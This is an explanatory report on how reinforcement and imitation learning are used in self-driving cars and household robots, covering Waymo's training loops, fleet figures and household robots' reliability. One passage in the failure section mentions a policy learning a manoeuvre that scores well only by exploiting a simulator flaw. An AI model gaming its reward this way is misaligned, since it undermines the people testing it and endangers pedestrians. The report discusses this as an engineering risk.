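# Reinforcement learning in self-driving cars and home robots: where learned control is in use and where its safety falls short

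## How a machine learns to drive or to do housework

Self-driving cars and household robots sense their surroundings, choose a movement and carry it out many times a second, with nobody working the controls. Engineers used to write the rules for choosing each movement by hand. Today the choice is often made by a neural network that learned from recordings of people, practice in a simulator, or both.

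A policy is the function that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. In learned control, researchers fit the policy to data or practice instead of writing it by hand. ALVINN, a driving network of the late 1980s, mapped camera images directly to steering commands, and the chipmaker Nvidia later did much the same with a system named DAVE-2. Both showed that a network could replace hand-written rules but struggled with rare situations, according to Xu, Cui and colleagues in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026).

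### States, actions and rewards

The state is the description of the situation that the policy receives. In driving, the state often contains the car's position, speed and heading, and the action often consists of an acceleration and a steering angle, as in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026). *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) covers only a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Its state contains the car's speed and the pedestrian's position relative to the car over the last several time steps, and its policy can brake hard, moderately or lightly, or keep the car's speed.

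The state includes the last several steps because a single snapshot shows where a pedestrian is, but not whether she is walking. The underlying mathematical framework, the Markov decision process, requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. Driving on a real street doesn't fully meet this requirement, since a parked van can hide a child from the car's sensors.

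After each action, the training software computes a reward, a number that scores the result. In the braking system, each round of practice starts when the car detects a pedestrian, with the car's speed and the pedestrian's position chosen at random. The round ends when the car passes, when the pedestrian reaches the far side, or when the car comes within a set safety distance, which counts as a collision.

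The aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a paper from Waymo and Google, use the standard objective:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy and $\pi^*$ is the best one. The state at time step $t$ is $s_t$, for example a car travelling at 40 km/h with a pedestrian at the kerb 30 metres ahead. The action $a_t$ is what the policy does in that state, such as braking lightly, and $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the resulting reward. The sum runs over all later steps because the benefit of braking now comes only seconds later. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random outcomes, such as where the round starts and whether the pedestrian steps out.

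An example with invented numbers shows how much the best policy depends on these settings. Suppose the car earns +1 for every second it keeps moving and −100 for a collision, and that if it keeps moving it has a one-in-ten chance of hitting the pedestrian five seconds from now. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per second, five seconds of progress add about 4.1 to the expected reward, and the possible collision subtracts 100 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or about 5.9. Stopping scores zero, so (ignoring what comes afterwards) the best policy is to stop. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the progress adds 1.9 and the possible collision subtracts only 0.3, so the best policy is to drive on. Driving on is also best if $\gamma$ stays at 0.9 but the collision penalty is cut from 100 to 30.

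Designers have to express everything they want from the car through $R$, including avoiding pedestrians, because the formula itself has no term for them. According to *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), designers generally build $R$ for driving by hand, combining terms for keeping up speed, following the lane and avoiding collisions. Household tasks can be set up the same way. For a robot arm that clears a table, the state might be the angles and speeds of its joints, the action a voltage for each motor, and the reward a point for every object in its place, with a small deduction for jerky motion.

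Reinforcement learning (RL) searches for a good policy by trial and error. The policy acts and receives rewards, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. This takes thousands or millions of steps, many of them bad. The practice happens mostly in simulation, because a car learning this way on real roads could hit people. The kind of simulation matters because some simulators only replay recorded traffic, so the other cars move but ignore whatever the policy does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to "stepping into a video replay". In closed-loop simulation, the surroundings react to the policy's actions.

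### Copying people

Imitation learning skips the reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, which they call the expert. In the plainest version, behaviour cloning, the data are pairs of a state and the action that the expert took in it, and training is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind of fitting that teaches a network to label photographs. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) gives the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

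$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell(\pi(a \mid s), a)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recordings, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and $\ell$ is a penalty for differing from the expert's action. If the human driver braked gently 30 metres before the crossing, the penalty falls as the policy gives more probability to braking gently there.

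Some recordings show where a vehicle went but not how the driver worked the controls. Lu and colleagues had over 100,000 miles of such recordings from San Francisco, cut into ten-second pieces, and calculated the steering and acceleration that would have produced each movement.

The imitation loss differs from the RL objective in two ways. First, it is averaged over states that the expert visited, whereas a car on the road encounters states that result from its own actions. A policy can therefore match the recordings closely and still drive badly once small errors lead it into states the expert never visited, a problem called compounding error. Second, the loss has no term for a collision. It penalises any departure from the human's action, so a harmless departure can be penalised as heavily as a fatal one.

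RL supplies what is missing here, and imitation in turn supplies a good deal that RL lacks. Lu and colleagues simply added the two objectives together, with a weight $\lambda$ on the imitation part:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + \lambda\, I(\pi)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward that RL maximises. $I(\pi)$ is the average log probability that the policy gives to the expert's recorded actions, which rises as the policy copies them more closely.

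The reward could be very simple because the recordings already covered most of ordinary driving. It was zero while the car stayed at least a metre from other vehicles and the road's edge, and negative when the car came closer. On the most difficult scenarios, the combined policy had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or departures from the road) than imitation alone. The policy trained by RL alone also failed more often than the combined policy, and it swerved and accelerated abruptly. The experiment is good evidence of how the car handles a given scene, but weak evidence of how it interacts with other drivers, because it took place in a simulator where other road users replayed their recorded movements.

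This is roughly why developers usually start with imitation and add RL afterwards. Imitation is quick and stable, and it produces a system that can already drive. Starting RL from that system avoids millions of clumsy early trials, and the reward can then be used to improve driving in rare, dangerous situations that recordings seldom cover. Xu and colleagues call imitation a "policy bootstrapper" and RL a "refinement engine". Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, describes a similar history in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), saying that it once relied heavily on data from human drivers and now also trains its driving software by RL in simulation. Waymo does not say how much of the cars' present behaviour comes from each.

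*Sumo* (2026) reports that RL in simulation has worked particularly well for teaching robots to walk on legs, a task for which researchers have more or less settled on standard rewards. Robots that handle objects in the open world, where sizes, weights and surfaces vary, have so far succeeded mainly by learning from demonstrations. A household robot may therefore learn to walk through RL and to handle objects from demonstrations.

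### The layers of a real machine

Engineers traditionally divide a self-driving car's work into several jobs. Perception finds a pedestrian in the sensor data, and prediction estimates whether she will step into the road. Planning picks a path and a speed, and motor control turns these into brake pressure and steering torque.

Any of these layers may be learned or hand-written. A car with a learned pedestrian detector and a hand-written planner "uses AI", and so does a car in which one network does everything, but the first car's planner was never trained, so its faults can't come from training. The robot in *Sumo* combines learned and hand-written layers. It moves over the ground using a policy trained with RL, while a search program tries out candidate movements in real time to decide how to handle the object.

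A modular design keeps the layers as separate subsystems. Engineers can inspect each one, but errors accumulate from one to the next. If the detector misplaces a pedestrian by a metre, the prediction will be wrong, and then the plan will be too. An end-to-end design maps sensor data to driving actions through one trainable system. Training can adjust the whole system together to improve the driving, but it is hard to see why the system acted as it did. Many designs combine the two approaches, with these layers still recognisable inside a network that developers train as a whole.

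"End-to-end" describes a system's structure, not how it was trained. An end-to-end policy may have been trained purely by imitation, while a car with separate software modules may include a planner trained by reinforcement learning.

The companies disagree about how much of the driving to merge into a single learned network. Waymo started with many specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, and has merged them into fewer, larger ones, but it does not use a single network from pixels to steering. Its cars keep an explicit representation of objects and roads, and a separate system tests every path that the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. An onboard check is a system of this kind, which runs on the machine and can reject or override the policy's proposal. Waymo's is itself partly learned, and the company lists RL among its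 techniques. The company told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that even the best models hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. That seems right, but Waymo is defending its own architecture against competitors', and its August post gives no failure counts for the alternative.

The closest equivalent in robotics to an end-to-end driving system is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction, such as "put the cups in the dishwasher", and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) limits the term to models that take both vision and language as inputs, and excludes those that only select from a set of ready-made skills. Older robots typically combined a separate vision system with either hand-engineered control or a policy trained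 by RL for one task, according to *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025). Like "end-to-end", the term VLA does not specify how a model was trained.

### Who is driving

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE, sorts driving automation into six levels by the role that the design gives to the human and the machine, regardless of the technology used. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and is neglecting it. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only for a moment.

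NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the American road-safety regulator's rule on reporting crashes, builds on these levels. At Level 1 a system helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it can control both. Both levels count as driver assistance, so a human driver must watch throughout and remains responsible. An automated driving system (ADS), Levels 3 to 5, does all the driving. At Level 3 a human must still be ready to take over on request, at Level 4 no one needs to be ready as long as the car stays within set limits, and at Level 5 there are no such limits. The order counts a prototype ADS as an ADS even when a safety operator is in the seat, so a car in an ADS crash may have had someone in it.

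The system is limited to its "operational design domain", the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the maker has approved it. The American standards institute, ANSI (2018), lists geography, traffic, speed and road type among the possible restrictions.

People can also take part from a distance. In remote assistance, a person advises a machine that can't determine what to do, for instance by indicating a way around a blocked lane, but the machine still controls itself. In teleoperation, the remote person controls it directly. The SAE standard calls this "remote driving", and CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) stresses that it is not really automated driving. Similarly, if a remote worker is moving a home robot's arms while it folds laundry, the folding is not evidence of how well the robot's policy works.

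### Where a failure comes from

If the car does not stop at the crossing, the cause may be reinforcement learning itself. The designers may have set the penalty for a collision too low relative to the reward for progress, as in the arithmetic above, or the policy may have learned a manoeuvre that scores well only because of a flaw in the simulator. A policy trained purely by imitation cannot fail in these ways because its training uses no reward.

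Any kind of learned control can fail when the situations it faces in use differ from those in its training, a problem called distribution shift. For example, a car may encounter a pedestrian in a carnival costume when its training contained nothing similar. Xu and colleagues list rare events among the weaknesses of imitation, and poor transfer to new cities and weather among those of RL, but the underlying problem is much the same.

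Other failures would affect any autonomous machine, whether its control is learned or written by hand. A car may stop correctly but block an ambulance, with nobody aboard to move it. Waymo says that driving without a human reveals situations that people would otherwise "unconsciously smooth over", a problem caused by the absence of a driver rather than by neural networks. Another example is a home robot that falls down the stairs when its battery dies.

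To classify a real failure, we need to know how the company trained the part that failed. If the company has not disclosed this, an outsider can say at most that learned control failed, not that RL did. Even full disclosure may not settle the question. A policy trained first by imitation and then by RL may brake late because the people it copied did, or because the reward favoured late braking, and someone watching the car cannot tell which.

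## Where learned control is in service on roads and in homes

### Cars

Waymo's fleet is the easiest to count because a company that recalls vehicles in the United States has to state how many. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently every driverless car it runs (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A June recall notice from NHTSA (2026) covered 3,871 vehicles, but only those with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. The November recalls also include the sixth, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

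Waymo plans to grow much faster than that, to 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) adds an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Based on the recalls, Waymo is about 3,500 vehicles short of the 2026 target with six weeks left.

In early September Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By late October it was in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Fleet sizes and service areas vary widely among them. Waymo doesn't publish fleet sizes by city, but Bloomberg estimates more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and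 only dozens in Denver or San Antonio (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The service area was over 900 square kilometres in Phoenix and about 130 in Dallas. These areas also change quickly. In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) across five of its markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

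California publishes the best figures on use. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, its busiest month so far in the state. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Total mileage therefore exaggerates how much people use the cars, but the empty miles still matter for safety because a car without passengers is just as able to hit someone.

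In August, Waymo said its cars had driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles in total. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that the total had passed 300 million by the end of October. If both figures were exact, each car in the fleet would have averaged roughly 300 miles a day in between, which is a lot for a city taxi, so the August figure was probably well rounded down.

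None of this is profitable yet. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that contains Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The division also holds other young businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's.

Nobody sits at the wheel of these cars, but they drive only where Waymo allows. The company maps an area in detail before it takes passengers there, and the cars use the map along with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). These limits can also tighten. In November Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide after California barred it from freeways in the state, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

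Most of the driving inside those limits is learned. Besides the driving models and the onboard check, Waymo uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to interpret unusual scenes such as a police officer directing traffic with hand signals. This model is too slow to control the car, so it only supplies hints to the faster networks that do.

Tesla has far more cars on the road with learned control, but nearly all of them need a driver. It sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to owners of its ordinary cars. The system can steer, brake and make turns through a city, but despite its name, it is driver assistance. By Tesla's count, it had over a million customers at the end of 2025.

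Tesla's robotaxi service, its attempt to do without the driver, began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. On 3 September 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so nobody aboard could take over in the usual way. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened an audit of the car the same day, says the Cybercab rollout began with "a small number" of vehicles. The population of about 1,000 it gives is an estimate of how many Cybercabs the audit concerns, not how many carry passengers.

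Other companies' published counts are mostly about a year old, and their fleets have very likely grown since. Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest Chinese service, reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, but that figure is eleven months more recent. Pony.ai and WeRide, also Chinese, each had around a thousand robotaxis around the start of 2026, some with a safety operator aboard. Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 with a carriage-like vehicle that has no steering wheel.

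Aurora, a driverless-truck company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one. Wayve, a British company, supplies its learned driving software to carmakers. Nissan plans to use it for driver assistance from its 2027 financial year.

### Robots in the home

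Robot vacuums and lawn mowers are the only robots that ordinary households own in large numbers. Together they make up a market of about $10 billion. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) expect that market to double within five years. Robot vacuums usually don't use RL. A typical one builds a map of the rooms and follows a route that a hand-written program computes. If it has a camera, a neural network may recognise cables and socks so that the vacuum can steer around them. The machines sell anyway because the job is narrow and a missed corner does no harm.

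Humanoid robots do very little housework, despite getting most of the attention. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 of them worldwide in 2025, but that only a number in the low thousands are working. Most of the rest went into entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) repeats this estimate from Bloomberg and also cites the accounts of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, where work is much easier for a robot than in a kitchen. Agility sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and took in $174,362. Zhou's numbers are one industry insider's guess, but Agility's revenue makes them more plausible.

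NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is the humanoid closest to being a household purchase. It weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft body. In its October 2025 launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X offered it for $20,000 with delivery in 2026, or for $499 a month with delivery at some later date. The company planned to deliver to American homes first and to other countries from 2027.

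It is not clear that any paying household has a NEO. The launch announcement only promises delivery. In July 2026, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected NEO to reach American homes towards the end of the year. By October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reported that humanoids had reached people's apartments and that NEO was already on sale. But 1X has been taking orders since the launch, so the fact that NEO is on sale doesn't show that any have been delivered.

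How much NEO can do by itself is almost as uncertain. 1X promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights. For any chore it doesn't know, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it through the job, and 1X hopes the robot will learn from the session. Mielnik expected operators to control NEO at first, and Компьютерра describes the operator as wearing a virtual-reality headset. The launch announcement doesn't give the share of chores that need such help, so a buyer can't tell from it how much of the $20,000 pays for the robot's learned policy rather than for access to a person. In July 1X showed new hands with a sense of touch and better control of force. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, thought them impressive but judged that NEO still lacked the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores.

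Its rivals are further from reaching ordinary buyers. Figure has shown its humanoids folding towels, loading a dishwasher and tidying around a sofa. Its current model, Figure 03, costs $130,000, according to Rivière and Denain. Unitree's G1 costs only $13,500. It has watered plants using software from another Chinese company, MindOn, but it spilled some water on the leaves and the floor.

Developers have also tested research robots in real homes. Physical Intelligence, an American company that mostly works with robot arms, trained one of its models on data from around 104 homes and then tested it in homes that weren't in the training data. These robots aren't products, but they provide better evidence about housework than most of the humanoids do, because a test in an unfamiliar home shows whether the policy works beyond the rooms it was trained on.

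| System | Number in service | Who supervises | What the maker says is learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 vehicles, November 2026 | Nobody aboard; remote staff can advise | Most of the driving, in a few large models, and part of the onboard check |
| Tesla Cybercab | "A small number" at launch, September 2026 | Nobody aboard has conventional controls | A single network from camera images to controls |
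| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Over a million customers, end of 2025 | The driver, at all times | A single network from camera images to controls |
| Robot vacuums and mowers | Millions | Usually nobody | Mainly the recognition of obstacles, where there is a camera |
| 1X NEO | On sale; home deliveries unconfirmed | The owner, with a remote 1X worker for unfamiliar chores | A model trained on real-world data |
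| Figure 03 | Demonstrations | Figure's staff | A pretrained VLA |
| Physical Intelligence | Research trials, some in homes | Researchers | A pretrained VLA |

### What the robots do reliably

A video of a robot folding a shirt doesn't show how many attempts it took or whether the robot could fold a different shirt. Rivière and Denain examined these questions in February 2026. They counted only robots that sense, decide and act without human control, which excludes teleoperated robots and the scripted arms that do most factory work. For each task, they chose the best-performing robot of any shape and assessed its success rate, speed, cost and ability to handle new objects and places. They call this last ability transfer, and they assumed a robot lacked it unless someone had demonstrated it.

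They then placed each task on a five-step scale. The lowest step is early research, where robots have done only fragments of the task. The second covers tasks with significant limits even in the lab, and the third covers tasks validated in the lab, where a robot has shown most of the necessary skills with reasonable reliability. The top two steps are pilot deployment and production deployment.

None of the six household tasks got beyond the lab:

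- **Folding laundry** was validated in the lab. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. One of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.
- **Tidying a bedroom** was also validated in the lab. Physical Intelligence's robot put clothes in baskets and made beds in homes it hadn't trained in, though often not at the first try.
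- **Cleaning a kitchen** had significant limits. Figure's robot could load a dishwasher, add detergent and start it, but it handled only larger items and no cutlery. No robot had also put things away and wiped the surfaces.
- **Taking out the trash** had significant limits. Tesla's Optimus dropped a bag into an outdoor bin. A wheeled robot from Loki Robotics carried one out of a building, but it had only one arm and couldn't tie the bag.
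- **Watering plants** had significant limits. Nobody had shown a robot coping with new kinds of plants, and 1X's demonstration with NEO didn't appear to be autonomous.
- **Cooking simple meals** was still early research. Robots had grilled meat and made a peanut butter sandwich, but none had managed a pasta dish or a salad from start to finish.

The robots were two to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain think speed hardly matters at home, where the owner can go out while the robot works, and that reliability matters more. They estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with over 90% success would find a large market even at about $20,000, the price of 1X's NEO. On their evidence, no robot could yet do both jobs that well.

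The review relies heavily on what companies chose to publish, so it probably overstates how well the robots perform. A company has little reason to release footage of its robot failing to fold a shirt. The review partly corrects for this by not assuming that results transfer, but it can't correct a success rate that a company measured on shirts it chose itself.

The review is also ten months old, and robots' household skills have been improving quickly. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an interview from June 2026, the designer of a set of household challenges admitted he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both by sight alone, after training on many demonstrations. A robot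 can beat such a challenge without succeeding every time. Rivière and Denain put the company's average success rate on these challenges at around 52%, which is remarkable for research but too low for a robot working in a home.

Robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which Ticong (2026) reported on in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. This is compatible with 95% success on T-shirts, because the 95% describes one company's robots doing one well-practised job, whereas the index covers household tasks in general. The index's figure is more relevant to someone buying a general-purpose helper.

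### Why the cars are ahead

Part of the gap comes from physics. A robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course without harm, as Rivière and Denain point out, but a hand reaching for a glass can't. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to touch nearly everything it works on and grip a wine glass differently from a cast-iron pan.

The other part comes from choosing where the cars drive. Waymo picks a city, maps it, tests there and opens the service street by street. When its cars kept entering closed freeway lanes, it could stop using freeways and continue on other roads. Its 4,488 cars are evidence that learned control works on roads Waymo has selected, with support from its sensors and staff, but not that the same cars could drive anywhere.

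Home robots have no such list. In its launch announcement, 1X names the chores that NEO should do but sets no limits on the home itself, such as the kind of stairs, the amount of clutter, or whether a toddler or a dog is around. Such limits would be hard to set and even harder to maintain, because families buy new pans, change the duvet and move the sofa without asking the manufacturer. The company also can't withdraw its robot from difficult kitchens as Waymo withdrew from freeways, because the customer may have no other kitchen.

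Robots fold laundry at scale when the job is narrow. In a commercial laundry, DYNA Robotics' machine folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed inspection.

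## How driving policies are trained

Copying recorded drivers is an easy way to start training a policy. But small errors compound, so a policy that matches the drivers' actions almost every time can still leave the road within minutes.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, and in situations like those in the recordings it chooses a wrong action once in 10,000 decisions. It would make 600 decisions in a minute of driving, with an average of 0.06 mistakes. If the car always got straight back on course, nothing worse would follow.

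But if the car never recovers from its first mistake, every later action is wrong too. One wrong turn of the wheel leaves it close to the kerb, at an angle that no recorded driver ever had, so the policy has no example to copy. The chance of a first mistake within a minute is about 6%, and on average it comes halfway through, with 300 decisions left. The expected number of wrong decisions is therefore about 0.06 × 300, or 18. Over two minutes, the chance of a first mistake and the time left after it both roughly double, so the expected number rises to about 70.

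The same reasoning works for any error rate $\varepsilon$ and any number of steps $T$. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and that mistake can spoil at most the $T-t+1$ steps from there to the end. Adding these up gives:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; T^2\varepsilon$$

In imitation learning, the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a quadratic bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that no better bound holds in general, because the error does grow that fast in some problems. According to *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, had already observed the effect in 1989.

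Most driving is less severe than this worst case, since a driver who drifts ten centimetres can steer back. Ross and colleagues show that if an expert could always recover easily from the policy's mistakes, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to $T$. This requires the policy to have a low error rate in the states that it reaches itself, not just in those the expert reached. Their training method, DAgger, is designed to achieve this. The policy drives, an expert labels each state it reached with the action she would have taken, and the policy trains again on the old and new examples together. After several rounds, the data include the awkward positions the policy tends to get into. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing video game, where a half-trained policy could drift towards the barrier without danger.

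Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that plain copying has a worse reputation than it deserves. They study an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and a single network that is used at every step and can represent that expert. If training maximises the log probability of the expert's actions, as in the imitation term of Lu and colleagues' objective, the error grows only linearly with the number of steps. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy didn't get relatively worse as tasks got longer.

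Human drivers' actions vary, though, and for such experts Foster and colleagues prove that squared growth is sometimes unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The squared bound therefore shows how badly errors can grow, but it doesn't reliably predict how they will grow for any particular car.

RL approaches the problem differently, by training the policy in closed-loop simulation. The policy encounters whatever states its own actions lead to, including bad ones, so it also practises recovering from them.

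### Adding a reward to imitation

The 2022 experiment by Lu and colleagues is still one of the clearest measurements of what RL adds. They used an actor-critic method, which trains two networks. The critic estimates how much reward will follow if the car takes a given action in a given state. The actor is the driving policy, and training moves it towards actions with high estimated reward. Training also includes an imitation term, which strongly influences the policy in familiar states, but the reward dominates in unfamiliar ones because there is little to copy.

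Most ten-second segments of city driving are uneventful and would have told the researchers little, so they trained a classifier to predict which scenes would end in a collision or near miss when an existing Waymo planner drove them in simulation. The classifier was trained on about 86,000 examples labelled by people. The researchers then trained driving policies on the hardest 10% of scenes and tested them on both the hardest 1% and the full range.

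| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in the simulator and is trained to make its whole drive resemble a human's. The headline figure of 38% fewer failures is measured against this method, which is a stronger baseline than behaviour cloning. Compared with behaviour cloning, the reduction is about 55%.

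The combined policy has an advantage only in hard scenes. Across all scenes, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often, though the gap is within the variation between training runs. The combined policy also drove only 88% as far as the human drivers, which gave it fewer chances to hit anything. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety, while a large one made the driving worse.

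Some of the failures were also artefacts of replaying recorded traffic. The team examined 40 failures of the combined policy, and in 15 of them a replayed car drove into the policy's car because the policy's car was no longer where the human driver had been. A real driver might well have braked. The team named reactive traffic as a next step, and Waymo now describes closed-loop simulation as central to its training.

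### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo starts from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. Its sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and quickly locates objects. Its vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, can, for example, prompt the car to take another route when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even though the lanes around it are clear. The World Decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the decoder learns from real-world situations, and its errors pass back through the other two parts, so all three adjust together.

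Waymo then adapts the foundation model to three jobs. The Driver produces the car's movements. The Simulator generates traffic that reacts to the Driver, along with synthetic camera and lidar data, and can turn a recorded scene into the same scene at night or in rain. The Critic judges how well the Driver drove, from traffic violations down to how comfortable the braking felt. (It shares only a name with the critic network in actor-critic training.)

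These adapted models are too big to run in a car and too expensive to run over hundreds of millions of simulated miles. Waymo instead uses them as teachers, training smaller student models to reproduce their outputs. This method, called distillation, usually gives a better small model than training one from scratch. The student Driver runs in the cars, where an onboard check reviews every path it proposes, and the student Simulator and Critic run in data centres.

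Two loops then improve the Driver. The inner loop is RL, which runs in the Simulator with help from the Critic. The outer loop starts with driving on real streets. For example, if a Waymo car brakes hard for a merging van it should have anticipated, the Critic flags the event in the driving logs. Waymo then generates a better response, such as slowing down two seconds earlier, and adds it to the training data. Waymo tests the retrained Driver in the Simulator, uses the Critic to confirm that the problem is gone, and releases the new version only after a safety review.

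The outer loop closely resembles DAgger because its examples come from states that Waymo's own policy got into, though generated corrections replace an expert's labels. Some of those states would never appear in records of human driving, which also explains why the company values its driverless miles so highly.

Waymo presents the shared foundation model as a strength because an improvement to it benefits all three systems, but an error in it could also affect all three. If the model misjudges an unusual kind of trailer, the Simulator may portray the trailer wrongly and the Critic may miss the Driver's mistake. Waymo says that without a discerning Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework", and some of that risk remains when both are built from the same model. Reports from riders and local communities, which Waymo also uses, offer some protection because they don't depend on the Critic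 detecting a problem.

### Driving learned without human drivers

In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself, as the best Go and chess programs did. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied this to traffic. The team, at Apple, built a simulator called Gigaflow in which a single network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. The network was trained without any human driving data.

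The worlds were simple, built from eight artificial maps with 136 km of road in total, which the software randomly stretched and mirrored. Each road user had to reach a series of points without crashing. The team varied the reward weights between road users, so some drove cautiously and others were prone to run red lights. The policy had no access to the other road users' weights, so it had to learn to cope with the full range of behavior.

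Gigaflow made up for its simplicity with scale, running 38,400 worlds in parallel on one machine with eight graphics processors and simulating 42 years of driving per hour. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million km, the run would cost under $8,000.

Skills appeared in stages. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps (counting each road user's steps separately), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps, they avoided collisions, but only those nearest the open lane got through. After 100 billion, all of them merged reliably.

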